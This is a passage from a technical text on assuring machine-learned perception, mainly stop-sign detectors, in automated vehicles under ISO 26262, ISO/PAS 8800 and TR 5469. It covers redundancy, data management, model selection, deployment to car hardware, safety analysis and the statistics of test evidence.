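| Two versions of the YOLO model | 85.5% | 76.8% | 0.72 |
| YOLO and RT-DETR | 90.4% | 72.6% | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD | 92.9% | 67.8% | 0.20 |

Architecture mattered much more here than in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiment, where the two architectures differed by only one layer, whereas the detectors in the last two rows work in quite different ways. A second camera or a newer version of the same model added little diversity. Five cameras with one model covered about as many errors as two different models with one camera.

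The figures for "at least one right" describe what a perfect voter could achieve, but a real voter can't always tell which channel is right. The best single model had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.588. Accepting objects that at least two of four models detected raised this to 0.609. With a fifth, weaker model and a three-vote threshold, the score fell to 0.559, and requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.410. Adding cameras reduced the score under every voting rule, partly because the researchers compared the side cameras' detections with the objects visible from the centre.

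### Splitting integrity levels under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 lets designers divide a demanding requirement between redundant elements, each of which then needs less rigorous development. ISO (2018) covers this *decomposition* in Part 9 of the standard, which is now under revision. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists these permitted splits, where the letter in brackets records the original level:

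- D into C(D) and A(D), or into B(D) and B(D)
- C into B(C) and A(C)
- B into A(B) and A(B)

Designers use decomposition when a complex element can't meet the higher level, when meeting it would cost too much, or when the element was not developed under ISO 26262. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. Without sufficient independence, both keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

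The voting rule affects whether the first condition holds. If either of two channels can trigger the brakes, each alone can satisfy the requirement to stop at a sign. But either alone can also cause unnecessary braking, so the pair provides no redundancy for the requirement to avoid unnecessary braking.

The reasoning suits conventional software fairly well. Two programs on separate processors can each calculate the correct braking force for every valid input, and engineers can look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or reused code. A learned channel has trouble meeting the first condition because it will always miss some objects. Werling and colleagues conclude that BMW's design does not meet this condition, so each sensor channel has to keep the original integrity level even though the other two can outvote it.

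They regard this as a limitation of the standard. Voting does stop a programming error or hardware fault in one channel from affecting the car's reaction, even if that channel also occasionally misses a pedestrian. They propose that a revised standard allow a numerical analysis, based on agreed assumptions, of how software faults and performance limits combine.

In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about applying decomposition to learned systems. They propose separate encoders for sensors such as camera and lidar, and a large neural network that merges the encoders' outputs. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder still supplies information. They compare this separation with the independence that ISO 26262 requires, but they report no experiments and leave verifying that independence to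 future work.

The comparison is weak because both paths lead into the same merging network, where one learned weakness could affect everything downstream. In the implementation described, the paths join even earlier: the software projects the lidar data onto the camera's image, and a single component processes the two together, so a calibration error could corrupt both. The design may well handle a camera failure better, but it does not provide two elements that can each satisfy the requirement alone.

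The measured correlations are another argument against decomposition when both elements are learned. ISO 26262 doesn't assign failure probabilities to software at each level, but in the older IEC 61508 the allowed probability falls by a factor of ten from one level to the next. If the same steps applied here, replacing one level D element with two at level B would require the second channel to make failures 100 times rarer. The correlation would have to be below 0.01. The most diverse pair of detectors in Nagao and Machida's experiment had an estimated correlation of about 0.2, which would make failures at most five times rarer.

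For now, designers can reasonably rely on redundancy to contain hardware faults and programming errors, while treating missed objects as a separate statistical problem in which the correlation between components' misses is measured or cautiously assumed. Splitting a requirement between a learned element and a conventional one is easier to defend, provided the conventional element can do the whole job alone, as a voltage cut-off can for a battery charger. A map of stop signs can almost do this for a sign detector, but it doesn't include temporary signs, so designers would have to exclude roadworks from the operational design domain (ODD) or leave the detector at its original integrity level.

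## Measures in training, model selection and deployment

Two detectors trained on the same pictures tend to miss the same signs, so a second channel can't make up for everything that goes wrong in training. Designers also need development measures, which reduce errors at their source. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools.

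### Data requirements and checks

ISO/PAS 8800 requires a *dataset lifecycle*, a defined series of steps for specifying, collecting, checking and maintaining data. Developers must trace the data requirements to the AI safety requirements and search the datasets for gaps that could lead to a violation of those safety requirements. The traced requirements and the search results become evidence for the assessor.

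Hawkins groups the data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The sign detector is for UK roads, but its data consist of about 52,000 camera images from German roads, in 43 classes of sign. The table shows how the developers handled this and what an assessor might ask.

| Data requirement | What the developers did | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | Used images from another camera with the same resolution and comparable performance | Do the height, angle, lens and colours match too? |
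| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed signs that the UK doesn't use | Where are the UK signs that Germany doesn't use? |
| Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Trained the people who drew the boxes and checked random samples | How many boxes did they check, and how many were wrong? |
| Every type of UK sign has equally many images | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit images | Can the car respond to all the merged signs in the same way? |
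| Images cover every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Added synthetic images where heavy rain was too rare | Does a model respond to synthetic rain as it does to real rain? |

The German images differ from UK ones in the position of the signs as well as their design. Germans drive on the right, so most signs stand on the right of the picture, and a model can learn to expect them there. Mirroring the images would move the signs to the left but also reverse the lettering. Tests on images from UK roads would be stronger evidence than an argument that the two countries are similar.

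The completeness requirement is also hard to meet. One image of each class of sign in each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations of conditions would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Some combinations are impossible, but even for the rest, one image of each would be very little data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, work through a smaller case with 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal, for example, that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Developers then have to explain why such a gap is acceptable.

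The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes a less demanding target called *pairwise coverage*, in which every pair of conditions appears together at least once. Hawkins's conditions form only 183 pairs, and one image covers 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen images of each sign would cover them all. Pairwise coverage can miss problems that arise only when three conditions occur together, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. For serious risks, the edition suggests considering stricter coverage, such as every group of three conditions.

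Wrong labels cause the model to learn wrong answers and distort the tests. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which three specialists labelled the images. When the specialists decided on each label together instead of by majority vote, the same model made 30% fewer errors. TR 5469 describes a labelling policy in which two people annotate each image independently and a third annotates a random 10%. An assessor can use their rate of disagreement as a measure of label quality.

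### Separating the datasets

Developers need separate datasets for training a model, comparing candidates and verifying the final choice. The term "validation" can be confusing because machine-learning developers use it for checks during training, whereas safety engineers use it for confirming that the finished system does what it should. Hawkins calls the three sets *development data*, *internal test data* and *verification data* and holds back 20% of the images in each class for internal testing.

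*Leakage* occurs when information from one data set gets into another, which makes test results look better than they should. This happens easily with video. If a camera records each sign in 30 consecutive frames and developers randomly pick 20% of the frames for the internal test data, more than 99% of the signs will appear in both the development and the internal test data. The test then partly measures how well the model has memorized particular signs.

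Developers can prevent this by assigning all images of a physical sign to the same set. They can demonstrate this to an assessor with a record of which locations belong to which set and an automatic search for near-duplicates. Grouping the images by sign also shows how little independent data they have. With 30 frames per sign, 52,000 images would show only about 1,700 signs, and holding back 20% would leave about eight signs per class for testing. Hawkins does not describe how the developers chose the 20%.

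### Training for difficult conditions

The developers in Hawkins's example took a network from a self-driving truck and continued training it on the sign images, which takes less time and computation than training from random weights. The network is a YOLO ("you only look once") model, which finds and labels objects in a single pass.

Hawkins justifies reusing the truck's weights by arguing that both vehicles meet similar driving scenes. An assessor might ask about camera height, since a truck's camera usually sits higher and captures signs from a different angle. The truck's developers may also have trained on some of the images in the car's test sets, which would cause leakage even if the car's own datasets were separate. To rule this out, the car's developers would need a list of the truck's training data. They could also train one candidate from random weights and check whether it misses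 different signs.

A model *overfits* when it learns details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. Common remedies include stopping training early and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Hawkins's developers used *mix-up*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and varied the size of the weight adjustments as training progressed.

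*Augmentation* adds altered or artificial images where real ones are scarce. The developers used simple mathematical models to add fog, and generative AI to add rain and glare. People then inspected random samples of the AI-generated images. If they checked 300 and found no faulty ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the AI-generated images were faulty.

However, an inspector can judge only whether the rain looks real to a person. If most images of heavy rain come from the same generator, the detector may learn to cope with the generator's visual traces rather than with rain. Hawkins's verification data also include augmented images. If the same generator produced them, they would contain the same traces and hide the problem. Developers should therefore save real images of heavy rain for verification, even if they have only a few hundred.

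In *adversarial training*, developers search for small changes to an image that cause the largest errors, then train the model on the altered images. *Randomized smoothing* averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input, which may take too long in a car that processes ten frames a second. *Fault-aware training* simulates hardware errors so that the network learns to tolerate them.

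To show that a measure works, developers can train the model with and without it and compare the results. They have to repeat the comparison in every important set of conditions, because new training data can change behaviour unrelated to the original problem. For example, adding synthetic rain to the training data might improve detection in rain but make it worse in glare. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition warns that developers can't test the effect of such data separately for each risk, although they usually can with conventional safeguards.

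### Comparing candidate models

Hawkins's developers trained many candidate models and used the internal test data to find those that met the performance and robustness requirements. From these they chose a *Pareto-optimal* model, meaning that no other candidate made fewer errors of one kind without making more of another. The table gives invented results for four candidates.

| Candidate | Missed signs, per frame | False detections, per frame |
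|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| B | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| C | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| D | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Developers can discard C, because B is better in both respects. A, B and D are Pareto-optimal, so the choice between them depends on how each kind of error affects the vehicle. If the car passes five stop signs an hour and has 34 usable frames of each, choosing A over D would avoid about three missed frames an hour but add about 250 false detections. That is probably a bad trade if the decision software already combines many frames, but it might be worthwhile if a single missed frame matters.

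A comparison of many candidates also favours lucky ones. If stop signs are a typical class in Hawkins's dataset, the internal test data contain about 240 images of them. If 50 candidates all had a true detection rate of 94%, too low for the requirement, and their results varied independently, the luckiest would probably score about 97% on those images. Real candidates share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the winner's score would still be too high on average. Developers therefore need fresh data to measure the performance of the model they select.

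### Independent verification

The outsiders who assembled Hawkins's verification data added images showing the extremes of each condition and combinations of conditions that human drivers or earlier automated systems find difficult.

Hawkins and colleagues advise keeping the verification data secret from the developers. If developers know that the model missed one faded sign beside a petrol station, they can train it to find that sign without making it better at finding other faded signs. The verification team can tell them that the model misses faded signs, but not share the pictures. The assessor can check the access records to confirm that the data was kept from the developers. For a more critical model, the verifiers may need to belong to another team or organisation.

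An assessor might still question the results for fog. The selected model kept the required mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. Hawkins aimed for the model to be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but the example includes no results for human drivers. Engineers would also have to convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres before the car could use it as a limit. DeepCert, the method behind the result, was designed for networks that classify whole images, so an assessor might ask how the developers applied it to a detector.

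### Reproducing a model

Training the same network twice seldom gives identical weights. Developers often start with random weights and present the training data in random order, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identifies this unpredictability as a conflict with the traceability that conventional safety standards require.

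*Configuration control* gives every version of the data, code and model a fixed identity. The team keeps the finished weights so it can always examine the exact model in the car. It also keeps the datasets, settings, starting weights, random seeds and software versions so it can train a closely comparable model later. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, links each test result to the version that produced it. The team records the reasons for its choices in the development log.

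The Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends recording the data's origin, quality and access permissions. It also warns about training on another company's computers, where an attacker could alter the training data so that the model passes ordinary tests but fails on inputs the attacker chooses.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) identifies the speed of development as a primary challenge, because safety checks have to keep pace with changing datasets. Teams can automate checks for missing labels, duplicates and gaps in coverage, but people still have to judge whether new images represent the right roads.

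### Failure analysis of the training process

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) lists how each part of a product or process could fail and what would result. TR 5469 recommends applying it to training. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides machine-learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from models in use, and lists typical failures and countermeasures for each.

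The team scores each failure for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number*:

RPN = S × O × D.

Fixed definitions make the scores less arbitrary. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. The detection scale runs from a chance of less than one in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance of more than one in five.

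The table applies the method to the sign detector, with invented scores.

| Failure | Effect | RPN before | Measure | RPN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators leave partly hidden stop signs unlabelled | The model learns to ignore such signs | 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 | Second annotator and random checks | 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 |
| Frames of the same sign enter both training and test data | The test overstates the detection rate | 8 × 5 × 8 = 320 | Split the data by physical sign and search for duplicates | 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 |
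| Someone releases the wrong model version | The car runs a model that nobody verified | 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 | Compare the file's hash with the approved one before release and at start-up | 9 × 2 × 1 = 18 |

The severity scores stay the same because the measures make failures rarer or easier to notice, not less harmful. Ranking failures by initial RPN can mislead, since releasing the wrong version has the lowest initial RPN but the highest severity. A team that worked strictly down the list would address this failure last, even though checking a hash to catch it takes very little effort.

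The template's countermeasures also need scrutiny. Schmitt and colleagues suggest documenting the transformations to address inadequate preparation of the model's input features, and tuning the algorithm's settings to address a wrong choice of algorithm. Documentation may help someone find a bad transformation but does not improve it, and tuning can't always make an unsuitable algorithm work, so the template is best used as a list of points to consider.

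The 2025 paper left a worked application for later. A follow-up by Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, *The ML FMEA in Action*, matches the method's documents to requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 and describes the method as a practical toolset. This matching should help teams prepare for an assessment, but it does not show that the analysis prevents failures.

### Moving the model to the car's hardware

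Hawkins quotes the ISO/PAS 8800 requirement on differences between the development and target execution environments but does not work through it. The example also excludes hardware faults.

One common change is *quantisation*, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. To convert 32-bit weights to 8-bit ones, software can divide their range into 255 equal steps of size

s = (w_max − w_min) ÷ 255

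and round each weight to the nearest step. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008. If one unusual weight stretches the range to between −8 and 8, each step grows to about 0.063, and every weight closer to zero than about 0.03 becomes zero.

Developers may also *prune* the network by removing less important weights, or use *distillation*, in which a smaller network learns to copy a larger one. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls for developers to analyse carefully whether any such change has reduced performance. The changes matter most for borderline detections. A clear sign with a confidence score of 0.95 will probably still be detected, but a distant sign that scored 0.51 may score 0.49 after the change and fall below a cut-off of 0.50.

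A *compiler* then translates the network into instructions for the car's processor, often merging calculations or changing their order. The code around the network can cause larger errors than rounding does. If the camera software outputs colours in the order blue, green, red but the model was trained on red, green, blue, every red stop sign will be blue in the model's input.

To find such differences, developers run the original and converted versions on the same images and compare the results image by image. The table shows invented results for 10,000 images that each contain a stop sign.

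| | Converted version finds the sign | Converted version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Original finds the sign** | 9,490 | 110 |
| **Original misses it** | 100 | 300 |

The overall detection rate falls only from 96.0% to 95.9%, but the new version misses 110 signs that the old one detected and detects 100 that the old one missed. If 60 of the newly missed signs were among 200 images of heavy rain, and none of the newly detected ones were, the detection rate in heavy rain would fall by 30 percentage points. Developers should therefore examine the newly missed signs separately for each set of conditions.

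They also need a tolerance for small differences in the boxes, since these affect the estimated distance. With a typical camera, a one-pixel error might change the estimated distance to a sign by about 0.1 metres if the sign is 10 metres away, but by about 10 metres if it is 80 metres away, so a single pixel tolerance would not suit both.

Agreement between the original and converted models does not show that either is correct, because the converted model inherits the original's mistakes. The final verification should therefore use the converted model, preferably on the car's processor. Otherwise an assessor could ask whether results such as the haze limit still apply to it.

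#### Hardware faults

Neural networks in cars often run on an *accelerator*, a processor built for the arithmetic they need. Radiation or electrical noise can flip a bit in its memory. Flipping the most significant exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5 changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the weight is quantised to an 8-bit integer with steps of 0.008, the worst single flip changes it by about 1. Quantisation can therefore limit the damage from a flipped bit, even though it makes the weights less precise.

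Research cited in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition found that deep neural networks are not very vulnerable to temporary hardware faults. Engineers can check this for their own network by altering individual weights, much as Skoglund and colleagues altered the inputs of their battery estimator, and then protect the sensitive parts. The finding may not extend to permanent faults, since a broken multiplier could corrupt many calculations in every frame. A car can detect permanent faults by regularly processing a stored test image and comparing the output with the known result.

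#### Timing

At ten frames a second, the detector has 100 milliseconds to process each frame. If one frame in 1,000 takes 250 milliseconds, the average processing time hardly changes, but the detector falls behind 36 times an hour. Such delays may occur on crowded streets, where the software has more boxes to sort, or when a hot processor slows itself down. At 70 km/h, when the car has eight usable frames, a delay of 0.2 seconds uses a quarter of them.

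Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle control loop whose execution time must stay within its limit in every operating scenario. Developers should therefore test on the actual processor while the car's other software is running. The evidence is a record of the longest measured times and an analysis of whether longer ones are possible.

### Confidence in development tools

Developers also rely on tools for labelling images, training networks and calculating test scores. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to demonstrate confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, according to the safety company UL Solutions. TR 5469 refers to ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 for judging how a tool's errors could affect the finished product. Those two standards require formal qualification for only some tools.

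A simple tool can need more attention than a complex one. If a fault in the training framework produces a poor model, independent verification should reveal the loss of performance. But if the program that counts missed signs is faulty, a poor model may appear to pass. Developers can check that program on a small set of images in which people have counted the missed signs by hand, or compare its results with those of a separately written program.

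The Bureau of Indian Standards edition distinguishes training tools from those that produce the software in the car. TensorFlow, a widely used training framework, is a general commercial product that is difficult to certify. TensorRT, which converts trained models to run on Nvidia processors, is certified. Certification gives some confidence in the converter, but developers still have to compare the original and converted versions of their own model, because the effect of rounding depends on the model's weights.

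Experience with a tool can also support confidence in it, although a new version may behave differently. The edition recommends checking whether a simulator suits the test, can reveal the relevant faults, implements its models correctly and matches real measurements.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI (ISO, 2024), such as the generator that added rain to Hawkins's images. The generator's users would have to justify its use themselves. For example, they could photograph the same signs in dry weather and in heavy rain, add synthetic rain to the dry pictures, and check whether the detector misses the same signs in both sets of rainy images.

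## Revising the design after tests and safety analysis

When tests show that the detector misses too many signs in real rain, its developers have to go back and change something. Hawkins follows a single pass through the development process, but expects a full project to repeat every stage as later findings affect earlier decisions. A revision has six steps:

1. Find a shortfall, through a test, a safety analysis or an incident on the road.
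2. Judge the risk, from how often the conditions occur and what the car would do in them.
3. Identify the cause, which according to Skoglund and colleagues may lie in the safety requirements, the datasets or the model's design.
4. Choose a change.
5. Check the change for side effects.
6. Update the requirements and the assurance argument.

Werling and colleagues work through a simplified revision for their scenario of a partly blocked lane. They simulated 100,000 encounters and estimated about one injury of at least medium severity per 890,000 hours of driving. That rate was about ten times the budget for all scenarios together. They used *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how strongly each input affects the result. The car's speed mattered most, because at higher speeds the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car took longer to stop. More accurate control of the car would have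 made little difference.

Two obvious changes would have had unacceptable side effects. Reacting after fewer repeated detections would have caused more false braking, and lowering the maximum speed would have made the system available much less often. The developers found in fleet data that the obstacles came from congested traffic in the next lane, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than neighbouring traffic. This brought the estimated risk within the budget without making any sensor more accurate.

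Developers have to compare design changes by their effect on total risk. If one scenario causes 80 of 100 expected injuries, reducing its injuries by 10% prevents eight, while a 90% reduction in a scenario that causes five prevents only 4.5. Making the system react faster in a dangerous scenario can also cause false reactions at any point in any drive.

### What safety analysis contributes

Tests reveal shortfalls only in situations that someone thought to test. Safety analysis can find other shortfalls before they cause an accident. Abbaspour and colleagues list several methods suitable for AI models, including fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

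*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes *fault tree analysis*, which starts with a harmful event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. Suppose the car drives through a stop sign if its brakes fail, or if the detector misses the sign and the map doesn't show it. If the detector misses one sign in 1,000 and the map lacks one in 100, both happen for one sign in 100,000. As with redundant channels, this estimate is too low if the two failures share a cause, such as the sign being temporary.

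A learned component also has no fixed failure rate to put into the tree. Electronic parts fail at random, but a model whose weights are fixed gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines the probability of failure through the inputs:

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) P(x).

The sum runs over all inputs x, P(x) is how often x occurs, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a model misses 4% of signs in clear air and 40% in fog. Overall, it misses 4.4% of signs where there is fog 1% of the time and 7.6% where there is fog 10% of the time. Analysts who put a single failure rate in a fault tree must therefore state the mix of conditions it applies to.

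*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a network of causes that can depend on each other and have more than two states. It applies both to an example perception system with two sensors, using illustrative numbers. In the fault tree, the system never missed an object when traffic was light, but in the network it still missed some, though 3.6 times less often than overall. A developer who relied on the fault tree could wrongly conclude that restricting the car to light traffic would prevent missed objects.

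FMEA works in the opposite direction, and analysts can apply it to both the finished system and its training. For the pre-processing step, they can list frames that arrive late, too dark or in the wrong order. The method is much less useful inside the network, because a single weight has no separate function that could fail. Analysts usually consider one failure at a time, so they may overlook a faded sign in light fog if the detector can handle either problem alone.

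STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so it can reveal dangers that arise even when every component works as designed. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes five steps: define the losses to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, work out why they might occur, and derive safety requirements. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) list four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to braking for a stop sign.

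| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The car doesn't brake for a sign hidden by fog |
| The controller gives the command when it is dangerous | The car brakes on a motorway for a sign on the exit road |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car starts braking when it is too close to stop |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes before it has stopped |

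The last example could happen without any detection error. As the car gets close, the sign leaves the camera's view and the detector correctly stops reporting it. If the decision software then treats the sign as no longer there, the car may roll into the junction, a failure that testing the detector alone would not reveal.

The analysis takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them. Analysts repeat the process when they modify the control structure, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes, so adding a monitor or sensor means analysing at least part of the system again.

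STPA can show that missing a sign is dangerous without explaining why the network missed it. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Only two covered the development process as well as operation, and none analyzed the model's internals. The researchers proposed adding data preparation, training and the network's layers to the control structure. In an emergency-braking example, these additions gave analysts more places to look for causes than an earlier analysis had, but the comparison does not show how many more real causes they would find.

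### Finding the cause

Developers can infer the wrong cause from test results. In another illustrative example from Gansch and colleagues, a camera system missed fewer objects in bright images because the weather affected both brightness and detection. Brightness by itself made detection worse. Brightening the images would have raised the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness reduced it to 5.39%.

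Developers can often test a suspected cause directly. If they suspect the images are too dark, they can brighten the same images, change nothing else, and count the misses again. If they suspect a lack of foggy training images, they can train the model with half, three-quarters and then all of the foggy images they have. A miss rate that falls from 12% to 10% to 9% suggests that more images would help. If the rate is 9% with three-quarters of the images and still 9% with all of them, the cause probably lies elsewhere, for instance in the camera's resolution.

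The causes of a failure are harder to isolate when a single network does the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan raised this issue in a UN working group in October 2026. Its concerns included how hard it is to see why such a network makes its decisions and to reproduce its behaviour, and the problems this creates for accident investigators.

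### Choosing a change

| Change | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data or training | The training data have too few similar inputs or wrong labels | Add photographs of signs in real fog |
| Model | Errors persist after developers improve the data | Use a network that processes larger images |
| Architectural measure | Another component can catch or cover the errors in time | Compare detections with a map |
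| Requirement | Analysis of the vehicle shows that the requirement doesn't match the risk | Adjust the detection range to the car's top speed |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The car can recognise the difficult conditions and respond safely | Exclude thick fog |
| Report to the designers of the encompassing system | The AI system doesn't fully meet its requirements | State the detection rate at each level of fog |

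Teams often need several of these at once. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the report even if the team also plans another change. One of the work products is a list of known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where they occur. An entry such as "reduced performance in fog" would be too vague, because the designers of the encompassing system need to know how thick the fog is and how many signs the detector misses in it.

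Changing a requirement is the easiest option to misuse. Suppose the model detects stop signs within 80 metres in 93% of frames instead of the required 95%. If the team justifies lowering the requirement to 93% by citing the test result, the car is no safer than before.

To justify a revision, the team has to start with the risk to people. A car with a top speed of 50 km/h needs 32 metres to brake. If the detector had to find signs only within 60 metres, the car would still travel 28 metres before it had to brake, which gives the detector 20 frames. The team could therefore argue for a detection rate of 95% within 60 metres if the decision software needs only a few detections. It would also have to consider faster cars. At 70 km/h, the braking distance is 63 metres, so a 60-metre range would be unacceptable.

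People responsible for the whole vehicle should approve such a revision, and the record should include the old requirement and the failed result. The team also needs new test data, because it chose 60 metres after seeing how the model performed on the old images.

Developers can also lower a risk estimate by replacing a cautious assumption with measured data. This is legitimate if they also accept data that raises the estimate. Werling and colleagues report that their estimates generally fell during development, but sometimes rose when data replaced earlier assumptions. Revisions can also make requirements stricter. In Abbaspour and colleagues' example, if the measured risk is too high, developers raise the confidence the car needs to continue hands-off driving from 0.80 to 0.85. The car would then probably ask the driver to take over more often.

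### Responding to the fog limit

The model selected in Hawkins's example met its mAP requirement only up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins mentions possible responses such as new requirements, design measures, more data and a limit on the fog in which the car may operate, but the example ends before the team chooses one.

Developers first need to know what happens above 0.5. The score might decline slowly or collapse, and the reason might be missed signs or false detections. They can then convert the haze level into a visibility. At a distance of d metres, fog reduces an object's contrast to roughly

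C = e^(−3d/V)

of its value in clear air, where V is the visibility in metres. Suppose a haze level of 0.5 means that half the contrast remains. The detector then reaches its limit when the visibility is about 4.3 times the distance to the sign. The table shows the consequences if the car needs 20 frames for detection before it brakes.

| Speed | Distance at which detection must start | Minimum visibility |
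|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 28 m | 120 m |
| 50 km/h | 60 m | 260 m |

The car can therefore cope with thicker fog if it slows down. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes temporary speed reductions among the possible responses to adverse weather.

The developers have four main options, and each calls for different evidence.

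| Option | New evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with more foggy images | Tests in real fog at new locations, and repeat tests in all other conditions | No model can find a sign that the fog hides completely |
| Add a visibility monitor | Comparison with accurate instruments, rates of missed and false alarms, and the time the car needs to respond | The car may enter a fog bank suddenly |
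| Add a second sensor | Both sensors' results for the same signs in fog, including joint misses | Fog also weakens lidar, and radar can't read a sign |
| Restrict the ODD | Proof that the car recognises the limit and can slow down or stop safely, and data on how often this would happen | The car is unavailable in thick fog |

Retraining might raise the limit, but as with synthetic rain, tests on artificial images alone wouldn't be enough to show that it did. Adding a second sensor requires the most new evidence, because both sensors can miss the same thing.

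Restricting the ODD works only if the car can detect when it has reached the limit, so this option also needs a visibility monitor. Regional weather reports are too coarse to show a fog bank around the next bend. If the monitor can overestimate visibility by 20%, the designers have to set the threshold for 50 km/h at 312 metres instead of 260.

For a first release, the best choice is probably to lower the car's speed in moderate fog and not allow automated driving in thick fog. The team would still have to test the detector near the limit, but it wouldn't have to prove the car is safe in thick fog, where good evidence would be hard to collect. It could retrain the model for a later version.

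### The cost of fresh evidence

Repeated revisions can make a test set less informative. Suppose a detector misses 6 of 3,000 signs, or 0.2%. Developers study the six pictures, add similar ones to the training data, and retest on the same signs. The new version detects all 3,000. But if the change helped only with signs that closely resemble those six, the miss rate on the road is still about 0.2%.

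This can happen even if no test image enters the training data, which is one reason to keep verification data secret from the developers. Developers can still use the old failures as a separate test set, run after every change to check that known errors haven't returned. A good result on that set is only weak evidence that there are no new errors.

A fresh test needs many signs. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the detector finds all of n independent signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a detector with a rate of exactly 0.1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

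0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The team therefore needs about 3,000 signs if it allows no misses, about 4,700 if it allows one, and about 6,300 if it allows two. It must choose the number of signs and the number of permitted misses before the test, because otherwise it could keep adding signs until the result looked good.

The car must also encounter the signs in the conditions being tested. If it passes five stop signs an hour, it would need 600 hours of driving in thick fog to pass 3,000 signs, or 60,000 hours of ordinary driving on roads where thick fog is present 1% of the time. Developers could save time by driving in foggy regions or putting up signs on a test track, but they would have to show that the results apply to the roads in the ODD.

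Even with fresh data for each test, a team that keeps trying until a version passes can end up accepting one that should have failed. Suppose it tests 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 0.1%, on separate sets of 3,000 signs. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. A team that expects up to five attempts could limit the chance of a false pass to 1% per attempt, but it would need about 4,600 signs for each.

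Testing components separately can reduce the retesting needed after a design change. If developers change only the camera's network, earlier results for the lidar remain valid. They still have to check how often the new network and the lidar fail together.

### Faults found after release

Some shortfalls appear only on the road. Werling and colleagues point out that developers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and traffic may change, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. Designers have to include recorders and shutdown functions before release because they can't add them to a car after an accident.

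Missed signs are difficult to log because the detector produces no detection to record. The car needs other triggers for saving data, such as sudden braking by the driver, a disagreement with the map, or a near miss. Each record should include the images around the event, the detections and confidence scores, the monitor's readings, and the model version.

The European Commission presented research in October 2026 on simple signs of danger, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This measure would help with rear-end collisions, but not with a car driving through a stop sign at an empty junction.

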